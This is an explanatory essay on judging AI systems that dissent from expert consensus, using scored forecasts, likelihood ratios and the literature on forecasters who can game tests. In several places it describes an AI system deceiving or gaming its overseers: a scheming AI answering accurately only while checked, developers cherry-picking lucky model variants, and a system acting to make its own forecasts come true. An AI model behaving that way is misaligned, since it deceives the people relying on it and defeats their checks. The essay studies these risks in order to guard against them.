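# Testing AI dissent from expert consensus by scored predictions and decisive experiments

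## What is asked of an AI system that disagrees with experts

Scored predictions and decisive experiments are a proposed way to decide how far to believe an AI system when it contradicts most specialists in a field. The system gives probabilities for events that will either happen or not, or it names an experiment whose result would distinguish its view from the experts'. People then look at what happens, so nobody has to judge the system's reasoning. A system dissents if it gives a substantially different probability from the experts' on a question of fact.

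The test is meant for disagreements that can't be settled by examining the AI system's argument. Suppose the system has found something real that a whole field has missed. Its argument may run to hundreds of steps, or rest on a pattern spread over more papers than anyone could read. Experts can check parts of it, but their judgement is what is in dispute. If a specialist finds the argument unconvincing, the argument could be flawed, or the specialist could just be reluctant to give up a familiar view. Laypeople are even less able to judge the argument. They can see that it is fluent, but that is weak evidence if the system could have argued just as fluently for the opposite.

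Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) treats that last problem as something to measure. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI and uses "epistemics" to mean how people come to know things. Finnveden compares an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade people of anything. If the two abilities are about equal, then the AI's success in convincing a hospital director or a minister is hardly evidence that its claim is true.

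An AI system that always sides with the experts is useless when it has found something new, although siding with them would probably work out fine most of the time.

### The procedure

In a fictional example, a panel of cardiologists recommends a drug in its guidelines for treating people after a heart attack. The panel is 90% sure that the drug reduces deaths in the first year. An AI system with access to the same studies puts the chance of that at only 20%. A hospital director, who is neither a cardiologist nor a statistician, has to decide whether to keep buying the drug.

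1. The system states its dissent as a probability on a definite question. "The drug does not work" won't do, because the director might act quite differently on a 45% chance that it works than on a 5% chance.
2. Somebody obtains a consensus forecast on the same question, meaning the probability that the experts' view assigns to the outcome. The clean way is to ask the panel's members before they see the system's figure. Failing that, somebody has to derive a number from what the panel has published. Guidelines tend to contain phrases like "strong recommendation" and no percentages, so the panel may well dispute the translation afterwards.
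3. The parties list outcomes on which the two views differ. This throws out more than one might expect. If the panel and the system both expect the drug to lower blood pressure, a forecast that it will do so earns the system a fine score and tells the director nothing about deaths. (A dissenter that picks its own questions has an obvious temptation to stock up on forecasts like that.)
4. They turn an outcome from the list into a resolvable prediction: a probability for an outcome that a third party can check by a stated date under stated criteria. Here it could be "the large randomised trial now under way will show significantly fewer deaths in the drug group, in its published main analysis, by the end of 2028", with a statistician whom both sides accept as judge. They also agree on what happens if the trial stops early.
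5. If no informative event is on its way, the system proposes an experiment and states in advance what each possible result would mean, including the results that would embarrass it. A decisive experiment is one whose possible results would shift the odds between the rival views strongly. It need not prove either.

Step 4 hides a small calculation. Being 90% sure that the drug works is not the same as being 90% sure that the trial will come out positive, because trials make mistakes. Say that if the drug works, this trial has an 80% chance of showing it, and that if the drug does nothing, luck still has a 5% chance of producing a positive result. Then the panel's view implies a probability of a positive trial of

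0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

and the AI system's view implies

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

So the gap between 90% and 20% shrinks a little, to 72.5% against 20%, when the two sides forecast a result that anyone can observe. If the trial had only a 30% chance of detecting a real benefit, the gap would be much smaller, with forecasts of 27.5% and 10%. Both sides would then predict a negative result, and the director would learn very little from getting one.

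### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the trial comes out negative, the panel's score is (0.725 − 0)² ≈ 0.53 and the AI system's is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A negative trial had a probability of 0.275 on the panel's view and 0.80 on the system's, so their scores are −1.29 and −0.22 using natural logarithms.

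| Forecast of a positive trial | Brier score if positive | Brier score if negative | Log score if positive | Log score if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 72.5% | 0.08 | 0.53 | −0.32 | −1.29 |
| AI system, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. They differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. The log score in the same case is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

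Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across many forecasts. If a system gives a 70% probability to each of fifty outcomes and thirty-five of them occur, it is well calibrated at that level. If only twenty-five occur, it is overconfident. The heart drug forecast alone can't show whether the system is calibrated, because a single event either happens or doesn't.

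### What a result does to a belief

Scores rank forecasters, but the director mainly wants to know whether the drug works. The useful quantity for that is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. A negative trial has a probability of 0.95 if the drug does nothing and 0.20 if it works, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 in favour of the drug doing nothing.

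Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes it in odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The panel starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 that the drug works. A negative trial divides those odds by 4.75, which leaves about 1.9 to 1, or 65%. The panel can therefore lose the forecast badly and still reasonably think that its drug probably works. A second, independent negative trial of the same quality would lower the probability to about 29%.

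A positive trial is stronger evidence because a useless drug so rarely produces one. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 in favour of the drug, so an honest AI dissenter that started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should end at 80% (4 to 1), on the experts' side. Before the trial, the director should ask each party for a forecast and for the probability it will give that the drug works after either result, and then hold it to those probabilities.

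How much to trust the forecasters is a separate calculation. The system gave the negative result a probability of 80% and the panel gave it 27.5%, so the result was about 2.9 times as probable on the system's forecast as on the panel's. (The 1.07 gap between their log scores is the natural logarithm of 2.9.) This is useful evidence in the system's favor, but a hospital that had good reason to trust its cardiologists before the trial still has good reason to trust them after it.

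### Disputes that the rule cannot settle

Suppose the AI system had accepted that the drug prevents a few deaths but objected that the benefit isn't worth the nausea or the price. No trial can settle that objection, but the parties can test the factual part of it (how many deaths the drug prevents, how much nausea it causes, and in how many patients). They may still disagree afterward, and the system's forecasting record gives it no special authority on how much nausea a year of life is worth.

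Courts are a harder case. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers AI systems that advise on bail. People disagree about the right decision partly over values, since they care about fairness as well as accuracy. But a fact is also missing, because if the judge jails the suspect, nobody finds out whether he would have committed another crime. Medicine has the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and go without it. Randomised trials can measure a drug's average effect on a group of patients, though not its effect on any one of them, but courts would have much more trouble justifying an experiment that jailed suspects at random.

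Predictions can test a claim about the past as long as there is still evidence to find. If an AI system rejects the historians' view of how a king died, and his grave is intact, it can predict what a laboratory will detect in his hair. If the king's body was burned and historians have already examined every archive, the AI's claim may be true, but it can't support that claim with a prediction.

Some claims are too vague to test. "The benefits of this drug have been exaggerated" is compatible with almost any trial result. The director should ask the system to make such a claim more specific. If it can't state how its predictions differ from the experts', he has nothing to test and should probably proceed as if it had never objected.

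### Where the idea comes from

The demand that a theory risk being proved wrong is much older than AI. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a confirming observation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if the theory were not true. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the Sun. Astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have found otherwise. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, in which a feeling of inferiority could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

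The likelihood ratio measures that riskiness. Adler's theory gives roughly the same probability to both men, so the ratio stays near 1 whatever happens, and nobody should change their odds. Popper would not have welcomed this arithmetic, since he denied that passing tests makes a theory probable. The procedure above uses his idea of risk but drops that denial, because a director with a budget has to act on some probability.

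In AI research the starting point was a worry about evaluation. Fluri and colleagues ask how anyone could evaluate a model that outperforms people, given that human opinion is then a poor stand-in for the truth. Chess already poses the question. Humans can't reliably tell whether a particular move by a superhuman engine is correct, but anybody can see who won the game. A forecasting record is the nearest thing to a final score in medicine or economics, with the drawback that one has to wait for the events. (Fluri and colleagues preferred not to wait, and tested whether a model's answers contradict one another, which can expose an error but can't show that any given answer is right.)

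Finnveden goes further and treats the record as a reason for trust. He writes that good evaluations of an AI's ability to find the truth would benefit from a longer history of AIs answering important real-world questions and turning out right or wrong. He also thinks keeping such records may catch on more easily for AIs than it did for people. Professions have been slow to start stating probabilities and keeping score, whereas AI developers already routinely measure their systems numerically.

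He also acknowledges that the evidence runs out for long-range forecasts. For questions about tomorrow's newspaper, AIs could write the questions, forecast them and resolve them the next day, in huge numbers. For events one to twelve months away there is less data, but enough to learn which styles of reasoning do well. Beyond a year he expects no ground truth to train on, so he proposes finding out which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts on the one-to-twelve-month questions and applying those lessons to longer-range ones. Part of the plan is to have a hostile team make the AIs as subtly misleading as possible and see whether the people taking their advice notice.

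The inference from accuracy on routine questions to reliability in disagreements with experts is the step with the least evidence behind it. A system could be right on thousands of routine questions and wrong on the rare one where it contradicts a whole profession, because routine questions are not a representative sample of such disagreements. It could also deliberately give accurate answers only while people are checking. Finnveden recognises this second danger. He says that if the hostile team succeeds, people should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about distant forecasts, and probably also about near-term ones in recognisably rare, high-stakes situations. Setting a treatment guideline for thousands of heart patients could be such a situation.

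Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises few concerns about forecasting itself, where accuracy is easy to measure and a good tool can build a "legible track record". It raises more about conceptual work, where people can't easily tell a clarifying idea from a merely satisfying one, and about very long-range forecasts, where the truth exists but nobody can get at it. It also warns that a mediocre tool could win trust early and keep it, partly by recommending itself. A public record of scored forecasts would help with this problem, provided that rival tools answer the same questions.

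### Developers' rules on disagreeing with experts

AI companies have begun to publish principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training its Claude models. Under it, Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants and no more, even where a scientific authority or a government agency has taken a different position. Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty.

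So Anthropic allows Claude to dissent, and even somewhat encourages it. But the rules on honesty don't require Claude to back its dissent with a prediction or an experiment, and neither do the passages on people's independence of thought or on human oversight. Those passages do come close to the reasoning behind such a rule. Anthropic writes there that trust in anyone's judgement usually depends on direct checks, a track record, or both, and that relying on an AI is healthy only where people's trust responds to how reliable it is.

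That seems right for everyday conversation, where it would be silly to expect a dated forecast every time a chatbot quibbles with a nutritionist. The heart drug is different. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it grants that clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that it becomes critical to predict and evaluate the model's behaviour. A disputed treatment guideline seems to meet that condition.

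OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they know and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the default of approaching questions objectively, and that a model should not adopt a slant merely because it guesses the user would like to hear it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) had explained that default mainly as a way to help users explore several perspectives where political or cultural viewpoints compete.

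These are good habits for an adviser. But a model could follow all of them, openly telling the hospital director that the drug probably doesn't work and giving an honest 20% chance that it does, without ever mentioning the trial that could prove the model wrong.

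## What scored predictions can prove, and how they can be won without knowledge

Suppose the AI system does name the heart trial, and also forecasts a few dozen other outcomes on which it and the cardiologists differ. As each outcome becomes known, the hospital director records a log score for each side. He can then subtract one total from the other to find how strongly the results favour one side.

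Take a single question, and say that the system gave a probability of *a* to what actually happened and the experts gave it *b*. Their log scores are ln *a* and ln *b*, and

ln a − ln b = ln (a / b)

The fraction a / b is the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts. Across questions, these ratios multiply and the leads in log score add, so a total lead of 3.0 means the results were about 20 times as probable under the system's forecasts as under the experts'. A director who initially gave the system's forecasts a 10% chance of being right, and the experts' 90%, should now give the system's 69%.

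He can also work out in advance how much a question is likely to tell him. Let *p* be the dissenter's forecast of some event and *q* the experts'. If the dissenter is right, the event happens with probability *p*, and the dissenter's expected lead is

p ln (p / q) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two forecasts agree and grows as they move apart. For 70% against 50%, it is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 ≈ 0.082. The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the expected lead reaches 20 to 1 after about 36 independent questions.

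| Dissenter | Experts | Expected lead per question if the dissenter is right | Questions for an expected lead of 20 to 1 | Dissenter's expected Brier score | Experts' expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.5% | 0.60 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 149 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.0031 | 960 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

The bottom row is the case against easy predictions. A dissenter that says 99% where the experts say 98%, and is right, has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, which looks superb next to the 0.21 of one that says 70%. But the experts would score 0.0100 on the same questions, and it would take about 960 of them to tell the two apart. The director learns roughly 26 times as much from a question of the 70% against 50% kind. (In expected Brier score, the dissenter's lead is just the square of the gap between the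 forecasts, so 0.04 in one case and 0.0001 in the other.)

Even with 36 questions, the result depends a lot on luck. If the true probability is 70% on every question, as the dissenter says, the dissenter has only a 47% chance of getting the 26 or more hits needed to pass 20 to 1. It also has a 9% chance of getting 21 or fewer, in which case the scores favour the experts even though they were wrong. It needs about 95 questions to have a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

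The director is better protected against wrongly favouring the system. If the experts' probabilities are correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in the system's favour is at most 1 in 20, however long the contest runs and whenever he stops it.

### Correlated questions

The table assumes that the questions are independent, and a dissenter can easily offer questions that aren't. Suppose the system forecasts five results from the same heart trial: no significant fall in deaths at six months, at a year, among men, among women, or among patients over seventy. It gives each result an 80% chance, and the panel gives each 27.5%. All five come true, and multiplying the five ratios of 2.9 gives more than 200 to 1. But if the five results were always going to come out together, the director has seen only one event, and the ratio is still 2.9 to 1.

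Forecasting in sequence solves this problem. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), both forecasters announce a probability before each event, after seeing how the earlier ones turned out. Multiplying a forecaster's step-by-step probabilities gives that forecaster's probability for the whole sequence, however strongly the events depend on each other. Once both sides knew the six-month result, they would be nearly certain of the other four, so the ratios for those four would be close to 1.

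Separate trials of the same drug have a milder version of the problem. After one negative trial, the panel's belief in the drug falls to 65% and the system's to 5%, so they give a second negative trial probabilities of 46% and 91%. The ratio is 2.0, down from 2.9 for the first trial. Later trials add less and less, and if the drug does nothing, the combined ratio levels off at 8, because the system initially gave that possibility 80% and the panel gave it 10%. Enough trials will settle whether the drug works, but they won't bring the case for the system *as a forecaster* to 20 to 1 unless it is also right against the experts on other questions.

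Survey statisticians use the rule of thumb that n outcomes, with a correlation of r between every pair, give about as much information about a hit rate as n / (1 + (n − 1) r) independent outcomes. Thirty-six questions with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and adding more such questions never raises that number above 5.

### Passing a test while knowing nothing

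All this assumes the forecasters are honest. A company that sells an AI adviser would like it to look knowledgeable whether or not it is. A group of economists and statisticians has studied for decades whether an ignorant forecaster can pass for a knowledgeable one, and the answer is mostly yes, at least when the forecaster is tested alone.

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts the early results on testing forecasters who announce a probability before each in an endless series of yes-or-no events, such as rain. A calibration test passes any forecaster who is well calibrated in the long run. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that anyone who announces the true probabilities will pass. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass, whatever the weather does, if they can choose their forecasts partly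 at random.

The forecaster can do this by looking only at his own record, without studying the weather. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days he gave 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days he gave 50%. He tosses a weighted coin to choose which of the two to announce. If it rains, announcing 50% improves his record and announcing 40% worsens it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right weights, the improvements and the damage roughly cancel on average, and the remaining errors shrink as a share of the growing number of days. This works whatever the weather, because the weather doesn't depend on his coin.

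Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise, and that the Brier score is a better one. They split the Brier score into a calibration part, which anyone can make arbitrarily small, and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups with different frequencies. In a town where it rains every second day, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from poor refinement. Someone who has noticed the pattern scores 0. So if a developer boasts only that its system is well calibrated, the director has learned very little. (A low Brier score needs something to compare it with as well, as the 99% forecaster shows.)

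Sandroni, first alone and then with Olszewski, showed that other tests share calibration's weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, assume that the forecaster may announce any theory and that the test will not reject the true one. Under those assumptions, no test can discredit a strategic forecaster within any fixed number of periods.

Several of these results use an argument from game theory. In the game, one player picks the process that generates the weather, and the other, the forecaster, picks a theory to submit for testing. A test that is fair to real experts must pass someone who submits the true process, so a forecaster who is told the process before choosing can pass. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in games of this sort if the players can randomise. There must therefore be some random way of choosing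 a theory that lets a forecaster who knows nothing about the process pass almost as reliably.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that they have to use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. For example, the tester has to know what the forecaster would say next Monday if it rained all this week, and what he would say if it didn't.

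*A Nonmanipulable Test* gives an explicit example. The forecaster submits a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. The tester has a fixed list of infinite sequences of outcomes, chosen so that every finite history begins at least one of them. For each whole number k, she marks a region around each listed sequence, made up of all sequences that share its opening stretch. She makes the stretch long enough that the theory gives the region around the i-th sequence a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i), so all the regions for that k together have a probability of at most 1/2^k. She rejects the theory if the actual events fall inside the marked regions for every k. The true theory passes with probability one, because the total probability of the regions shrinks to zero as k grows. But whatever random method an impostor uses to choose his theory,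 he is certain to fail on some sequences of events.

The director can't do much with this. The test needs an infinite sequence of events to reach a verdict, although a finite version exists with a small risk of rejecting the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni show only that the test can reject an impostor, not that it is likely to, or that a theory which passes is anywhere near the truth. The sequences that expose an impostor form a large set in a topological sense, but they can still be extremely improbable. And if the impostor thinks only a few processes might be generating the data, he can randomise so that the test is very unlikely to reject him under any of them.

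No doctor could write down a complete theory of that kind anyway. An AI system comes closer, because its developer can freeze a copy and question it about histories that never happened. That might eventually make this family of tests more practical for AI systems than for people, but the tests would still have their other weaknesses.

### Tests that compare two forecasters

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that the impossibility result reverses when a test compares the impostor with a second forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

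Suppose a hidden coin toss every morning sets that day's chance of rain at either 10% or 90%. Anyone who sees only the weather will find that it rains on about half of days, at random, so a forecaster who always says 50% can't fail a fair test based on the weather alone. But he falls behind a rival who knows each day's chance by an average of about 0.37 a day in log score. After eight days, the rival's expected lead corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

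Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a test that compares likelihoods. It can reach any desired precision within a fixed, finite time, and it doesn't require forecasts for histories that didn't happen. The uninformed forecaster can escape detection only by making forecasts close to the informed one's, in which case the tester loses little by listening to him.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration with a cross-calibration test, which looks at the occasions when a particular pair of forecasts came up together, such as 40% from one forecaster and 30% from the other. The event can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so if the pair keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail. In the actual test, forecasters announce ranges of probability instead of exact figures. Someone who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass whatever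 the others do. If such a person is among the forecasters, an impostor fails for all but a topologically small set of possible processes.

If nobody knows the truth, a stricter version still prevents two impostors from both passing, except on a small set of outcomes, but it also fails some true experts. According to *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, however, impostors can jointly beat tests that let them state precise probabilities. Sandroni and Olszewski's *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009) examined this weakness further. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) summarises the 2009 result as showing that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has infinitely many data points.

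The tests can also pick the wrong forecaster. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes two forecasters who differ only on the first day, when one is certain of an event and the other is slightly less sure. Suppose the second gives it 99% and the event happens. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01 and never changes, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test names the certain forecaster as the better one. If 99% was the true probability, the test had a 99% chance of picking the wrong forecaster. An adviser should therefore report the size of the ratio along with the name of the leader.

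Cross-calibration has the opposite fault. Suppose two forecasters are certain of opposite outcomes on the first day and agree every day after that. One of them said that something was impossible and it then happened, yet both pass, because the test counts only pairs of forecasts that recur infinitely often. An AI system's dissent about one drug could easily be a one-time disagreement like this, which the test would ignore.

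In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky start from three conditions that a comparison of two forecasters should meet. The result should not depend on who the forecasters are. If one forecaster has the right model, the comparison should be very unlikely to favour the other overwhelmingly. And if an event occurs to which one forecaster gave a higher probability than the other did, there should be some chance that the comparison favours that forecaster. They prove that essentially only the likelihood ratio, rescaled so that the two forecasters' marks add up to 1, meets all three conditions. On a negative heart trial the system's mark would be 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74. They also show that if one forecaster is right and the other differs from it by a noticeable amount on enough occasions, the marks will with high probability settle on the right one. The number of occasions needed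 depends only on how much accuracy the tester demands.

The scores can't show whether either forecaster is any good. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The likelihood ratio favours the 60% forecaster, reaching an expected 20 to 1 in about six days, even though the true probability of rain is 50%.

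### Which assumptions fit an AI system and a consensus

The theorems about a lone forecaster apply to a tester who has no prior views and must avoid rejecting a true expert whatever the world is like. They are less worrying for the director, who can start from the panel's 72.5%. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester with prior beliefs can usually separate informed from uninformed forecasters with a likelihood test. The test does reject an informed forecaster when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities by herself, but this seems tolerable because the director would then have had little need of the dissenter.

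If the consensus forecast is used as that prior, Stewart's set-up looks much like the proposed rule for AI dissent. Strategies that pass a calibration test without knowledge also stop working, because a forecaster gets no credit for saying 50% at random intervals when the experts' forecasts are the benchmark.

The theorems about two forecasters apply less well here. Their strongest conclusions require one forecaster to know the true probabilities, and in a dispute over a heart drug, probably neither does. They also require a long run of events, with both sides revising their forecasts as they go. An AI system can revise every hour, but a guideline panel may not meet again for years. Unless someone keeps asking the panel's members for new forecasts, the system will earn points just for having seen more recent news.

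Requiring the comparison to ignore who the forecasters are is reasonable for two strangers, but not for a profession with a long record and a system released last spring. The director can set his prior odds to reflect what he knows about each forecaster.

Even without these assumptions, the likelihood ratio measures which set of forecasts did better and by how much. Concluding that the winner knows something requires either a lead too large to be explained by luck or an independent reason to think that one side was informed.

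### Contracts that only the informed would sign

Another approach is to ask the forecaster to put money on its claims. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays a fee for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. A real expert will sign because they are nearly sure to pass. If the test can be passed without knowledge, an impostor will sign too, and the contract is useless. If the test is non-manipulable, an impostor who judges a deal by its worst case will refuse, though one more willing to take risks might still sign.

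Barreras and Riascos avoid the exotic test with a contract that pays the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores, plus a small bonus for taking part. If the contract were applied to the heart trial at €1 million per point, the AI system's developer would receive about €490,000 if the trial came out negative and pay about €560,000 if it came out positive. Leaving the bonus aside, a developer that believes its system's 20% forecast expects to gain €276,000, and one that privately agrees with the panel expects to lose the same amount. The contract works on a single event, so it suits a one-off dissent, but it assumes that an uninformed forecaster plans for the worst case, including the possibility that its rival knows the truth. Barreras and Riascos also point out that two uninformed forecasters can both collect the bonus by agreeing to submit the same numbers.

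(The natural party to such a contract is the developer. It isn't obvious what an AI system would lose by paying a fine.)

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, September 2026) first restates an older impossibility result. If an expert is someone who already holds certain beliefs and can't learn more, then any contract acceptable to every possible expert is also acceptable to every charlatan. Whitmeyer and Zhang then suppose instead that an expert is someone who knows where to look. Two advisers may give the same odds on a clinical trial, even though only one could design and interpret a pilot study.

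Under their contract, the adviser receives a fee, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Their example has two possible outcomes and two rival models, each of which assigns a probability of 3/4 to a different outcome. A pilot study points to the correct model three times out of four. Suppose the fee is $46, the penalty is $100 and the study costs $5.

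- An adviser who thinks the models equally likely and can't run the study will pay the penalty half the time. It expects to lose $4 and should refuse.
- An adviser with the same beliefs who can run the study will name the outcome that the study tells against. It pays the penalty 3/8 of the time, so it expects 46 − 37.50 − 5 = $3.50 and should sign.

A charlatan who is confident in one of the models will still sign the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to experts will also be acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs. Their own contract also requires an adviser who is indifferent to risk, and rough knowledge of how much the research costs and how much it helps. Still, this idea of expertise seems right for AI systems that can search the literature and analyse data. A system that has only learned from textbooks may match the experts' probabilities, but it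 can't improve on them when there is more to find out.

### Winning cheaply

Most dissenters can look good by choosing safe questions, which is much easier than exploiting a theorem. The remedy is to score every forecast by the difference between its score and the consensus forecast's score. Where the two forecasts agree, the difference is zero whatever happens. Subtracting the experts' score gives an honest forecaster no reason to misreport, because its own forecast can't change that score.

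The director has to add up the margins, though, rather than count the wins. A dissenter who knows nothing can answer 99% whenever the experts say 98%. If the experts' 98% is correct, the dissenter beats them on about 98 questions in 100 and gains a total of about 1.0 in log score, but it loses about 1.4 on the other two, so it scores worse than the experts overall.

Relative scoring fails if the benchmark is poor. If an assistant derived the experts' number from the words "strong recommendation", beating it doesn't show that a system can beat cardiologists. A dissenter can also choose questions that the experts are known to answer badly but that have nothing to do with the dispute. For example, cardiologists may always overestimate how fast trials recruit patients. A system that has spotted this will outscore them, and the director may wrongly take its lead as support for its views on the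 drug.

So someone other than the dissenter should choose the questions. If the experts choose, they have good reason to look for the system's weak points, but also to pick questions on which everybody agrees or on which luck matters more than knowledge, because a draw leaves the consensus in place. Choosing questions at random from a list, as the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench does, removes both sides' influence but gives it to whoever compiles the list. A random question about cardiology will also rarely bear on the drug in dispute, so random selection is better for testing general skill than for settling one disagreement. A sensible compromise might be for each side to nominate outcomes it thinks the other will predict badly, and then to choose among them at random.

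Vague wording lets a dissenter claim success after the fact. "Doubts about the drug will grow" could count as true if one professor wrote a letter questioning the drug. If the experts word the prediction, or can veto the wording, they will remove most of the ambiguities that favour the AI system. An easy check is to invent several possible outcomes beforehand and have two outsiders decide separately how each would resolve. If they disagree, the question isn't ready. Nobody can foresee every case, however, and even a precisely worded question can resolve on a technicality that has little to do with the dispute.

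A dissenter can also be vague about when it will be ready to make a prediction. In *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) propose a test that requires the expert to submit a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. They assume that the expert's theory can be learned from data and then used to predict, as standard statistical models can. If a system can't name such a date, the director has a reason to stop waiting.

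Fortune tellers have long made many predictions and reported only the hits, and software makes this very easy. If experts give each of ten yes-or-no events a 50% chance, a developer can run 1,024 variants of a system, one for every possible pattern of results, with each variant giving 90% to the outcomes in its own pattern. One variant is bound to get all ten right, and its likelihood ratio against the experts will be 357 to 1, even though its predictions used no knowledge of the events.

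A complete public register deals with this if it lists every variant and every forecast, with each entry dated before the outcome. The director can then average the ratios over all 1,024 variants, which gives exactly 1 however the events turn out. But a register can't show forecasts that nobody entered. A developer could test its variants privately for a year and register only the best one. This is harmless if the register scores only later forecasts, since a lucky variant's luck will not continue, but the earlier record should count for nothing.

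If the system may skip any question, it will answer where it has an edge and skip the rest. This isn't dishonest, and the ratio on the questions it answered is still sound as long as it skipped the others before anyone knew the outcomes. But a system that forecasts only trials of well-studied drugs may build up an excellent record, and the danger is that the director will then trust it about a new drug.

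Penalizing each abstention discourages the system from abstaining, but under relative scoring it can avoid the penalty by repeating the consensus forecast, which scores exactly zero. A larger penalty only leads to more copying. It probably helps more to publish, for each type of question, how often the system's forecasts differed from the experts' by at least ten percentage points and how well those forecasts scored. The director would still have to guess how well the system's dissent would do on any type of question where it has never dissented.

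All the theorems above assume that forecasts don't affect events, but a prominent AI system's forecasts might well affect them. Suppose the newspapers report that the system gives the heart drug only a 20% chance of working. Some patients in the trial stop taking their pills, the difference between the two groups shrinks, and the trial comes out negative. The system then scores well partly because its forecast was published. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If the system warns that the hospital will run out of blood in August, and the hospital orders more, an accurate and useful warning will score badly.

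Relative scoring makes the first kind of case worse, because the system gains most where it can make a confident consensus wrong. A public register also makes it worse, by spreading the forecast. One remedy is to seal the forecasts. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them now, which fixes the text without revealing it, and opens them once the events are over. But a sealed forecast can't help a director who must decide this month. Forecasts can instead be conditional, with one probability if the hospital orders more blood and another if it doesn't, though events will resolve only one of the two.

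None of these safeguards stops a system that can act to make its predictions come true. If it can trade shares, write to doctors or operate laboratory equipment, it can influence outcomes without press coverage of its forecasts, and sealing them would only make the connection between its forecasts and its actions harder to notice. The director should probably refuse to score such a system on any outcome it can affect.

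## What makes an experiment decisive, and when it is worth its cost

A forecasting contest depends on which events are coming up. If no trial of the heart drug were under way, the hospital director would have to commission one. Before spending the money, he would want to know whether any result could settle the dispute.

*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) gives the best-known advice on designing decisive experiments. It attributes the much faster progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics, compared with other sciences, mainly to method. Researchers in those fields listed rival hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, ran it cleanly, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained. For instance, after Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, nobody knew whether the strands stay together when a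 cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes and found that the strands separate.

Platt also recommended a question to put to anyone with a theory: "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?"

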